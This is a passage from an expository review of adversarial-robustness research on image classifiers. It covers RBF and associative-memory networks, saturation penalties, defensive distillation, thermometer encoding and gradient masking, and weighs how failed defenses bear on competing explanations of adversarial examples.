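Full images vary too much for a modest number of centres to cover them, but small patches vary less. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, applied RBF filters to 3 × 3 pixel patches. They fitted the filters to clean patches with expectation maximization, a clustering algorithm, which produced 24 filters for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10. Their RBF-CNN rebuilds each patch as an average of the filters' centres, weighted towards the best matches, plus random noise. It then passes the rebuilt image to an ordinary convolutional classifier.

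This is closer to purification than to the RBF networks of 2014, since the classifier itself remains nearly linear. Nandy and colleagues trained it on rebuilt images. For a second version, they added images with added noise and one precomputed set of PGD perturbations to the training data.

They ran many attacks, including an adaptive one that combined BPDA with averaging over 50 random draws. Under the strongest attack on each dataset, the second version kept 88.4% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 46.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, compared with 85.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The first version fell to 39.4% on MNIST, so much of the second version's robustness there came from the extra training examples.

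Some of the rest probably came from masking. Against the first version on MNIST, PGD with access to the network left 78.3% accuracy, while PGD examples transferred from an undefended network left 39.6%. Athalye and colleagues listed stronger transfer attacks as one of the signs of masking. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack left 46.2% accuracy and the adaptive attack left 49.8%, so the adaptive attack was not the strongest possible. When Nandy and colleagues switched off the random noise at test time, Carlini and Wagner's attack cut accuracy to 20.9%. The readable patterns in the network's gradients, which they took as evidence against masking, do not explain why transfer worked better.

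### Dense associative memory

A classifier can also store typical examples without using RBF units. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, used a network with 2,000 "memories". Each consists of a 784-pixel pattern and ten label weights. To score a class, the network compares the result with that class switched on and switched off. Roughly, a memory contributes

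F(a + b) − F(a − b)

where a measures how well the image matches the pattern, b is the memory's weight for the class, and F(x) is xⁿ for positive x and 0 otherwise.

With n = 2 and a larger than b, a memory's contribution is 4ab, which grows linearly with the strength of the match, a. Krotov and Hopfield treat this case as equivalent to a network of rectified linear units. For larger n, the contribution is roughly proportional to aⁿ⁻¹. If two memories with equal label weights match an image with strengths 1 and 0.9, the second contributes 90% as much as the first at n = 2, but only 5% as much at n = 30. At high n, one or a few memories therefore determine the answer, so training turns them into prototypes. The memories are features that several digits share when n is low, but most resemble a single typical digit when n is high. Test error stayed between 1.4% and 1.8% throughout.

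To make adversarial images, they changed each test digit towards the network's second-choice label and stopped one step past the decision boundary. Images made for the n = 2 and n = 3 models fooled both of those models, but the n = 30 model classified 97% of them correctly. That model also gave only about 10% confidence, the lowest possible with ten classes, to speckled noise that the n = 2 model labelled with 98.5% confidence.

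The power-30 model was still vulnerable to adversarial images made for it. Krotov and Hopfield's examples look like two digits blended together, or like one digit with a faint "ghost" of another, while those made for low-power models look like the original digit with a little speckle. They argue that a person should find the blends ambiguous too. They did not report perturbation sizes, so it is unclear how much harder the power-30 model is to fool. The 97% figure measures transfer of images that had barely crossed another model's boundary, a much easier test than a direct attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size.

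Strong nonlinearity accounted for only part of the gain. An ordinary network did better with the higher powers than with rectified linear units, but worse than the associative memory.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, gives a mathematical guarantee for a related task, recalling a stored pattern after an attacker flips some of its bits. In a network with N units and p stored patterns, recall succeeds if the attacker flips a share of the bits in each sweep (a round of N updates) smaller than

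½·(1/n − 2(n − 1)p/Nⁿ⁻¹)

provided that the patterns are well separated and recall starts close enough to the right one. With 784 units, 1,000 patterns and n = 3, the limit is 16% of the bits, or 128 per sweep. At n = 30 it is below 1.7%, or 13 bits. The guaranteed tolerance therefore shrinks as the power rises, whereas Krotov and Hopfield's images improved. This is not a contradiction, because Gaikwad describes the bound as conservative, and it applies to recalling binary patterns, not to a trained classifier under a gradient attack.

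### Untested more than refuted

None of these results refutes the 2014 idea. Goodfellow and colleagues' narrow claim, that a shallow RBF network loses confidence when fooled, held in their test and has a clear mathematical reason. There is little evidence for the broader hope of a deep network of strongly nonlinear units that is both accurate and hard to fool. Of the later designs, only de Alfaro's and Krotov and Hopfield's changed the classifier's units throughout. De Alfaro's was tested against a weak version of PGD, and Krotov and Hopfield's mostly against transferred images. Both experiments used MNIST, with each image flattened into a list of pixels.

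The RBF output layer and the patch filters were tested against stronger attacks and were partly vulnerable. Both kept ordinary convolutional layers that an attacker could exploit, so their failures are weak evidence about networks without such layers. In all of these cases the designers ran the attacks themselves, which is a weaker check than the independent attacks that Athalye and colleagues ran on input filters.

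Training difficulty explains much of this gap. Goodfellow and colleagues could not fit deep quadratic models even to MNIST, and de Alfaro's networks needed artificial gradients to match the accuracy of sigmoid networks. MNIST is also a poor dataset for detecting an advantage, because even rounding pixels to 1 bit removes most small perturbations. A fair test would need a deep RBF or prototype network that classifies photographs well. It would also need an attack that searches within a fixed budget for images close to a wrong centre, starting both from the original image and from images of the target class.

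## Saturating activations and other added nonlinearity

Deep networks of RBF units proved hard to train. Another way to make a network less linear is to keep its ordinary units and push them onto the flat parts of their activation functions. A sigmoid unit adds up its weighted inputs to get h and outputs

σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h))

The slope of this curve is σ(h)·(1 − σ(h)). At h = 0 the slope is 0.25, so raising h by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.025. At h = 8 the same change raises the output by only about 0.00003. The unit is then saturated, meaning that a small perturbation to h barely changes its output.

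Saturation blocks the training gradient in the same way. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so ten layers of sigmoid units at h = 8 would shrink a gradient by a factor of about 10³⁵. This is why engineers keep most networks nearly linear, and why Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models that are easy to train are easy to perturb. A defense that relies on saturation has to let the network learn before its units saturate.

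### The saturation penalty

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, accepted the linear explanation and based their defense on the brain. The branches of a biological neuron contain electrically active channels that act like switches, so the neuron can add up only between ten and a few hundred inputs linearly. Many branches are far above or below their thresholds, where a small change in input has little effect.

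To imitate this, they added a penalty to the training loss, summed over every unit in every layer:

λ·(distance from h to the nearest point where the activation function is flat)

They borrowed the penalty from Goroshin and LeCun's saturating autoencoders. A rectified linear unit is flat for every negative h, so the distance to the flat region is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid is never exactly flat, so they penalized its slope instead. They started λ at zero and raised it in small steps during training, which they found essential.

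The table gives their results on MNIST. Each cell shows accuracy on clean digits, then accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

| Training | Sigmoid network | Rectified linear network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.41% | 99.35%, 5.62% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 92.27%, 81.71% | 92.29%, 91.04% | 99.32%, 83.83% |
| Saturation penalty | 97.01%, 94.43% | 95.24%, 94.59% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

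The saturated networks outperformed adversarial training without training on any adversarial examples. Their accuracy under attack was within three points of their clean accuracy, as we would expect if the attack had left most of the digits unchanged.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried multi-step attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label. The Adam optimizer could not make the saturated network label certain 3s as 7s, even after 30 million steps. L-BFGS, another optimizer, fooled an ordinary network within one or two steps but usually failed to fool the saturated one in 1,000. When it started from the digits the saturated network was most confident about, it succeeded in only five cases.

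The attacks, as described, had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so their failures look less impressive as evidence of robustness. An attacker with no limit can replace a 3 with a picture of a 7, which the network correctly classifies as a 7. If an unlimited attack fails, its search has got stuck, and Athalye and colleagues later listed this kind of failure as a sign of gradient masking.

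### Brendel and Bethge's reply

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, traced the result to the arithmetic of the attack. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained their own sigmoid and rectified linear networks with the saturation penalty and reproduced the effect. FGSM left the sigmoid network at 96.6% accuracy and the rectified one at 98.0%, against 2.5% and 0.2% for ordinary networks.
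2. They looked at the gradients that FGSM was using. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network.
3. They counted the images affected. For 97.9% of them, every entry was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left these images unchanged.
4. They computed the gradient on a softened copy of the network, in which they had reduced the gain (the factor that multiplies h inside the sigmoid). They then gave the resulting adversarial images to the original, unsoftened network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%.

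The zeros come from rounding. Once h passes about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(h) to exactly 1, so the slope σ·(1 − σ) becomes exactly 0. Suppose a unit has h = 5,000. Multiplying h by a gain of 0.001 gives 5, where the output is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066. The unit is still almost fully on, but its gradient now has a usable sign, and FGSM uses only the sign. The same idea underlies the substitute gradients that Athalye and colleagues later used against input filters.

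In the rectified network, the saturation was in the softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. Brendel and Bethge scaled down the last layer's activations when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

They did not have the original source code and could not rule out differences in implementation or settings, so they concluded only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical effect. They did not test a convolutional network, the type that had reached 98.45%, or repeat the attacks with many steps. Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published a reply.

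One part of Nayebi and Ganguli's argument did not depend on gradients. The penalty produced mostly near-zero weights and a few very large ones, which they argued protects even a linear classifier. For a weight vector of length 1 over 784 pixels, the absolute values add up to 28 if all the weights are equal, but only 3.2 if ten are equal and the rest are zero. An attacker with a fixed budget per pixel can then move the activation only about a ninth as far. This holds for a linear unit, but Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks had a similar distribution of weights and still failed.

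### Flat at the image and flat across the budget

Like the Jacobian penalties, the saturation penalty acts only at the training images, so it may do little for robustness. Suppose a sigmoid unit has 784 inputs with weights of magnitude 0.005, and an image gives h = 0.8, so the unit outputs 0.69. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.25 can lower h by 0.25 × 0.005 × 784 = 0.98, to −0.18, and the output to 0.46.

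Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten raises h at the image to 8 and the output to 0.9997. The slope there is nearly zero, so the unit counts as saturated. But the attacker can now lower h by 9.8, to −1.8, and the output falls to 0.14. h reaches zero at ε = 0.204 both before and after scaling. Scaling makes the function flatter at the image and steeper at the boundary, but it does not move the boundary.

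Fontana (2021), in *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons*, argues that with saturation defenses in general, a modest perturbation moves a unit from one flat region to the opposite one if the unit's weights add up to a large total. The weights in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks did spread over a larger range than those in ordinary networks.

Nayebi and Ganguli's own measurements also show the cliffs. They moved in a straight line from a typical image of one digit to a typical image of another and tracked how fast the predicted probabilities changed. In ordinary networks the change was gradual. In saturated networks the output stayed constant over long stretches and then switched abruptly. At the switch, the saturated network was sensitive to only one direction in input space, while the ordinary network was sensitive to several. Nayebi and Ganguli took both properties as protection against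 attackers who follow gradients. The flat stretches do hide the way to the cliff, but the cliff can still be close to the input, and an attacker needs only one sensitive direction if they can find it.

To fix this, Fontana also limited the weights. Each unit's positive weights add up to 1, and its negative weights to at most 1 in size, so a change of 0.25 per input can move the weighted sum by no more than 0.5. Fontana combined this with the saturation penalty, a steep sigmoid on each input, and a term that rewards units whose inputs tend to be active together. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained this way classified 96.4% of clean digits correctly. At ε = 0.25, its accuracy was 76.9% under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while the same kind of network with ordinary training fell to 0.2% under FGSM.

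PGD did more damage than FGSM, as expected when gradients are usable. But Fontana reported only these two attacks, both on a small MNIST network, so the result needs an independent test. The table of results covers only the full set of measures, so Fontana could not attribute the result to the saturation penalty alone.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, saturates the output of the network instead of its hidden units. It uses a temperature T, a number that divides the class scores z before the softmax:

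probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum over all classes j of e^(zⱼ/T))

The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its predicted probabilities as the labels for a second network, also trained at that temperature. The defender then runs the second network at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of adversarial attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%.

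Because training divided the scores by 100, the network learned scores roughly 100 times larger than usual. After training, the scores are no longer divided. A margin of 10 between the right class and its nearest rival becomes a margin of 1,000, and the gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of about e^1000, or 10⁴³⁴. The smallest positive 32-bit number is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

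Dividing all the scores by T again changes no label, because the largest score stays the largest. Carlini and Wagner did this to restore the gradients, and the older attacks worked again. Brendel and Bethge used essentially the same fix for the rectified network. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the class scores directly and so bypass the softmax, succeeded on distilled networks 100% of the time. Nayebi and Ganguli had criticized distillation for not addressing the linearity of networks and for lacking a test against FGSM.

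### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) puts the nonlinearity at the input. The stated purpose was to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow, who helped design the method, had blamed for adversarial examples in 2014. The method replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, one per level, and sets each bit to 1 if the value exceeds that level. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

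Ordinary rounding also ignores small changes, but it leaves one weight per pixel, so a unit's response still rises in equal steps along a straight line. Thermometer encoding gives each level its own weight. A unit's response can then rise sharply as a pixel goes from 0.4 to 0.5 and stay flat from 0.5 to 1, so a large change to a pixel need not have a large effect.

PGD needs a gradient with respect to the pixel, which the bits do not provide. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack that searches over the encoded values and used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, they reported 79.16% accuracy, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier defense.

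Athalye and colleagues noticed a warning sign in the published tests. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack with full access to the defended one. They attacked the encoding with BPDA, using a ramp in place of each hard step. (Their printed formula for recovering the bits rounds the ramp down, which would give zeros. Rounding it up gives the right encoding.)

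| Network (CIFAR-10, budget 0.031) | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the ramp attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Encoding alone gave no measurable gain over an undefended network. With adversarial training, the encoded network's 30% accuracy was well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Madry and colleagues' network, which had no encoding. The encoding lowered accuracy by weakening the attack used in training.

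*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the data. It treats thermometer encoding as rounding in a different notation and argues that no such scheme is likely to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### k-winners-take-all

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues masked gradients deliberately with a k-winners-take-all layer, which keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. If a layer computes 3.00, 2.00 and 1.99 and keeps two, the next layer receives 3.00, 2.00 and 0. If a tiny change in the image then raises the third value to 2.01, the next layer receives 3.00, 0 and 2.01. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, its sum drops from 5.00 to 0.99. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop.

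With many units, such switches occur all around every image, so a gradient is valid only in a tiny region. Xiao and colleagues argued that the jumps stop gradient attacks but do little harm to training. If so, the method would have avoided the trade-off between easy training and robustness.

A jagged loss surface can still have an overall slope. Researchers who re-evaluated the defense that year estimated this slope by comparing the loss at many random points around the image, instead of using the exact gradient. Following the estimate in small steps reduced the accuracy of even an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 from around 50% to below 1%, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

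### Activation shape in adversarial training

All of these designs made gradients harder to use. Adversarial training needs good gradients to find strong perturbations and to update the weights, so smoother activations may help. In 2020 Xie and colleagues reported that replacing rectified linear units with smooth activations improves adversarially trained networks. They attributed the gain to better gradients during the search for adversarial examples.

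A rectified linear unit has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A smooth version rounds the kink. One example is

(1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αh))

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, peaks at α/4. With α = 1 the slope takes a distance of 4.4 to go from 0.1 to 0.9. With α = 28 it takes 0.16.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this peak systematically, using three related families of smooth activations and three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rose with the peak, was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, and then declined. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. GELU, Swish, Mish and ELU are common smooth activations.

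| Activation | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.362 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Tuned, best of the three families | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Smoothness alone did not help. Among the standard smooth activations, GELU barely beat the rectified linear unit, and the other three did worse. The peak doesn't explain their order either, since ELU has the highest peak of the four and the lowest accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and compared a tuned activation with untuned ones, so a repeat might find a smaller gain than the 3.4 points in the table. The rise and fall across all three training methods is stronger evidence than any single number.

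Their explanation concerns how flat the loss is with respect to the network's weights. They showed that the activation's second derivative enters the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and that the loss's second derivatives were smallest when the activation's had a peak value between 4 and 10. Earlier work had linked a loss that is flat in the weights to better robustness on new images, but this flatness does not directly show how the loss changes with the input. They also measured it in networks with ordinary training, while the robustness figures come from adversarially trained ones, so the link between the two is a correlation across different networks.

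The activations that did best are almost as linear as the rectified linear unit. At α = 28, which gives a peak of 7, the smooth function above differs from the rectified linear unit by at most 0.025. It is nearly straight on both sides of zero and never saturates for positive inputs.

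## Does a failed defense refute the explanation behind it?

Brendel and Bethge broke the saturation penalty, so it is tempting to conclude that linearity was never the problem. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders left the classifier easier to fool, which might suggest that adversarial examples do not lie off the data manifold. Neither conclusion follows, because an explanation predicts a robust network only if several other things are also true:

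- **Remedy:** the defense removes the cause that the explanation names.
- **Training:** the defended network still learns to classify well.
- **Attack:** the test finds the adversarial examples that exist, within a budget too small to change an image's true label.

If a defended network turns out to be vulnerable, the explanation behind the defense or at least one of the assumptions linking it to the defense is false, but the result does not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general.

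Taken alone, Duhem's argument would let supporters protect any explanation forever by blaming something else. Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule out some observations, objected to excuses that nobody could test. An excuse is more credible when someone has checked it separately. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the collapse of FGSM training to a loss surface that was no longer nearly linear, and they measured the change. Nobody has checked the hope that deep RBF networks would resist attack if they could be trained.

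How strongly a failed defense counts against the explanation behind it depends on how much we trust the defense's other assumptions. Suppose we give the explanation a 50% chance of being right. If it is right and the other assumptions all hold, the defense works. Otherwise, the defense has a 10% chance of working. If the other assumptions have a 90% chance of all holding, a failure lowers the explanation's probability from 50% to 9%. If they have a 30% chance, it falls only to 41%. These numbers are invented, but most early defenses look more like the 30% case.

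### The defenses one by one

The table applies this reasoning to each defense. The last column shows what the rival explanation implies about the defense, or what both explanations imply where neither clearly led to it.

| Defense | Explanation | Prediction | Outcome | Assumption that failed | Would the other explanation expect this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Pocket | Noise moves the input out of its pocket | Restored just over a third of a convolutional network's adversarial digits | None; the claim that pockets are small failed | Yes, since random changes mostly cancel |
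| Rounding and JPEG | Pocket, loosely | A slight disturbance restores the label | 0% accuracy once attackers went through the filter | Remedy; attack in early tests | Yes |
| Denoising autoencoder | Off-manifold claim | The cleaner returns the input to the data | Smaller perturbations fooled the combined network | Remedy, since the cleaner only approximates a projection | Yes, since both are compatible with the off-manifold claim |
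| Diffusion purifier | Off-manifold claim | As above | Much of the reported robustness disappeared under better attacks | Remedy; attack in early tests | Yes |
| Detectors | Off-manifold claim | Adversarial inputs have low density | Informed attackers evaded them | Remedy, since the scores only stand in for density | Yes |
| Contractive and Lipschitz penalties | Neither clearly | Smaller slopes require larger perturbations | Held, with modest gains | None | Yes, both |
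| FGSM training | Linear | One gradient finds nearly the worst perturbation | Often collapsed to near 0% under PGD | Attack used in training, once the loss bent | Yes, since it expects strong nonlinearity |
| PGD training | Neither clearly | Training on strong attacks gives robustness | Partly held | None | Yes, both |
| Shallow RBF network | Linear | Low confidence when fooled | Held on MNIST | None | No, since it blames nonlinearity |
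| Deep RBF network | Linear | Accurate and hard to fool | High training error | Training | Unclear |
| Saturation and thermometer encoding | Linear | Less linear networks are harder to fool | Most of the claimed gain disappeared | Remedy; attack in early tests | Yes, since it expects no gain from more nonlinearity |

Only the result for shallow RBF networks clearly favors one explanation, and it concerns confidence on a single dataset. The noise result is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, but it doesn't show that networks are too linear. In most of the other rows, the outcome is about as likely under either explanation.

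### What a working defense confirms

PGD training still works after years of attacks, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because it is hard to name an explanation of adversarial examples under which we would expect it to fail. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as pockets and Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, yet both groups trained on them. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, and PGD training had a 90% chance of working under the linear explanation and 80% under the pocket explanation, its success would raise the probability of the linear explanation only from 50% to 53%.

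A very different explanation predicts the same success. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) argue that as a network learns from more data, its average error can shrink much faster than its worst error. Their example has only two training points, at 0 and 1 on a line, with opposite labels. A classifier built from one family of polynomials changes its answer once between the points. A classifier built from Chebyshev polynomials also fits both points, but it oscillates between them, so its label flips back and forth. These stretches of wrong answers are much like pockets, and they come from nonlinearity.

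Barati and colleagues removed the oscillation by choosing the training points well. A Chebyshev classifier of degree 30 quickly stopped oscillating when trained on points near its likely errors, but not when trained on evenly spaced points, even many of them. Adversarial training also adds points where the loss is high, so by their account it should help. They concede that their account does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs.

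The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. PGD training is a severe test of whether a network can become more robust, but not of explanations of why ordinary networks are vulnerable.

### Shared mistakes and ensembles

Tests that examine the cause directly, without a defense, are more informative. One is the transfer test in which Goodfellow and colleagues compared the wrong labels that three models gave to the same adversarial digits. When both models being compared erred, the linear softmax classifier gave the same label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the shallow RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

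Of all the digits that the maxout network misclassified, including those the other model got right, the softmax classifier gave 54.6% the same wrong label and the RBF network 16.0%. Goodfellow and colleagues cautioned that these lower figures mostly reflect how often each model errs. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the softmax classifier erred on about 65% of the maxout network's mistakes and the RBF network on about 29%.

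The gap is in the predicted direction, but the RBF network's 54.3% is also high. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would match 11% of the time, although the true baseline is higher because some digits resemble each other. The RBF network may be partly linear, or all three models may have learned the same patterns from the same digits. The models also differ in accuracy and depth, so a cleaner test would compare models that differ only in how linear they are.

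"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used an ensemble to test the idea that each network has its own quirks, which averaging should cancel out. The twelve maxout networks differed only in the random seeds for the starting weights, the dropout masks and the choice of training batches. The ensemble still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve networks and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

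If the misclassified regions depended on accidents of training, the eleven untouched networks should have outvoted the one under attack. Their failure to do so is good evidence against pockets peculiar to each network. But all twelve networks had the same design and were trained on the same digits, so the test cannot rule out pockets that come from either. The result is also only weak evidence for linearity, since anything the networks learn in common would produce it.

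### Linear classifiers without the problem

Tanay and Griffin tested the linear explanation on linear classifiers, where hidden nonlinearity can't account for the results. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, on 5,000 images of each. It separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right.

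This classifier has no adversarial examples in the usual sense. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to change every pixel in the right half of the image by 0.5, which turns that half grey. Changing those pixels by another 0.5 in the same direction produces a genuine image of the other class. The classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

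Tanay and Griffin call the problem "very artificial", and the result refutes only a strong form of the linear explanation. Barati and colleagues say this form predicts that every linear classifier is vulnerable and that vulnerability increases with dimension, and they regard both predictions as refuted. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote only that a linear model "can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality". The result does not refute this weaker claim, but the claim does not identify which classifiers will be vulnerable.

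Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of dimension by comparing classifiers on the same handwritten 3s and 7s at two image sizes. To fool the classifiers on 99% of the test digits, they needed a typical change of 0.16 per pixel for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones. They made the extra pixels by interpolation, which added hardly any new information, so the test doesn't show what happens when each added input carries a weak signal of its own.

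The more telling experiment, by Tanay and Griffin, kept the classifier linear and changed only how tightly it fitted the data. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white training images with pure noise. With suitable regularization, which here means tolerating some training mistakes, the noise barely changed the classifier. Without regularization, the classifier fitted every noise image, and its weights turned almost at right angles to the sensible direction. Tiny perturbations that looked like random noise then fooled it. The experiment showed that linear models can be robust or fragile depending on overfitting.

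### Measuring linearity inside a network

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured how linear real networks are. A network of rectified linear units is made up of many pieces, and its output is an exactly linear function of the input within each piece. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one piece to the next. Earlier methods sampled points along the line and could miss some crossings.

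One test used two straight lines from each image, one to an FGSM version that the network labeled differently and one to a randomly perturbed version at the same distance. If the network were linear around the image, neither line would leave the linear piece it started in, but both crossed many pieces. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line, though the ratio was 0.99 or lower for a quarter of the lines.

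Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that this test is stricter than the linear explanation requires, because a network could have a hundred pieces with almost the same slope and still be nearly linear. They compared the gradient on each piece with the gradient at the original image, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

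That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The error covers the whole gradient, but FGSM needs only the slope along its own direction to keep its sign and rough size, so the gradient can change a lot in other directions without affecting the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had traced a maxout network's class scores along the FGSM direction for one digit and described them as "conspicuously piecewise linear". Every maxout network is piecewise linear, so the length and slope of the pieces matter more, and one digit is little evidence about either.

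Even so, the result undermines the early argument that FGSM's success shows networks to be nearly linear. FGSM succeeded on every image Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in this test, even though the gradient at the image was a poor guide to the gradient further along. They also found up to five times fewer linear pieces around images in adversarially trained networks, which fits the earlier distinction between a steep function and a straight one.

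In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues tried to change linearity instead of measuring it. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, reasoning that smaller weights weaken the linear response. Under FGSM, the amount of weight decay clearly affected average confidence, but the accuracy curves for the different amounts kept crossing. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but that they could not blame it for the loss of accuracy.

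Their experiment has the same flaw as the defenses in the table, since the intervention may not have changed the property it targeted. Weight decay makes a network less steep, but not necessarily less linear. They also used only FGSM, a weak attack they chose deliberately so that differences between networks would remain visible.

### Four rivals and their predictions

Several later explanations account for the same record of failures and successes, and each has its own implications for defenses.

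**Boundary tilting.** Tanay and Griffin argue that a class boundary can lie close to the data if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. If an image lies at a distance of 1 from an upright boundary, tilting the boundary 81 degrees towards such a direction reduces the distance to 0.16. In their example, where the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so it hardly affects test accuracy.

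If this explanation is right, better regularization should help, and a filter in front of an unchanged classifier should help little unless it removes low-variance directions. In a classifier separating 3s from 7s, strong regularization kept the weights within about 4 degrees of the line joining the average 3 and the average 7, while weak regularization let them turn about 83 degrees away from it. But regularization worked only on raw pixels. After whitening, which rescales each direction to the same variance, a classifier with 1.5% test error could be fooled by changes of around 10⁻¹⁸. Tanay and Griffin could only hypothesize that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same problem.

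Li and colleagues report a consistent result. They removed the CIFAR-10 training images that ten shallow networks all misclassified, then trained a deeper network on the rest. Removing the images made the deeper network more accurate on adversarial images and slightly less accurate on clean ones. A network that does not have to bend its boundary around odd examples may leave more room around the others. This test also used a weak attack, and Li and colleagues describe the test as indirect.

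**Non-robust features.** Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Barati and colleagues write the condition as

average of y·f(x) > average of y·f(x + Δ)

where f is the feature, y is the label (1 or −1), and Δ is the adversarial perturbation. In the best-known experiment, researchers perturb each training image towards a wrong label and then relabel it to match. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabeled images learns to classify ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations must contain real information about the classes.

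This explains transfer without requiring networks to be linear, since different networks learn the same features from the same data. It also predicts that an ensemble will not help and that robust training will reduce clean accuracy, because the network has to give up useful features. Both predictions match what has been observed. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, since the set of inputs they confidently assign to a class has far fewer dimensions than it does in ordinary networks.

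Gorton and Lewis start from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent the features overlap. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the target, and raising all 50 adds 0.5. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small unless an attacker changes many features together. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

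They tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks stored more of them and were generally easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. Vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

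Because Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, they trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of robust training. These autoencoders try to represent a layer's activity using only a few active features at a time. They reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. In the last stage of an ordinary network, clean images activated an average of 126 features, FGSM images 128, and PGD images 351.

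They take better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition, and cite Popper to argue that a hypothesis deserves credit for a surprising prediction even if someone can later find another explanation. The result may not meet Mayo's stricter standard, because activity that varies in fewer directions might be easier to reconstruct regardless of the amount of superposition. If superposition is the main cause, robustness uses up capacity, so wider networks should become robust more easily, and a filter in front of the network should do little. Wider networks did help Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training and the certified networks, but several other explanations also predict this.

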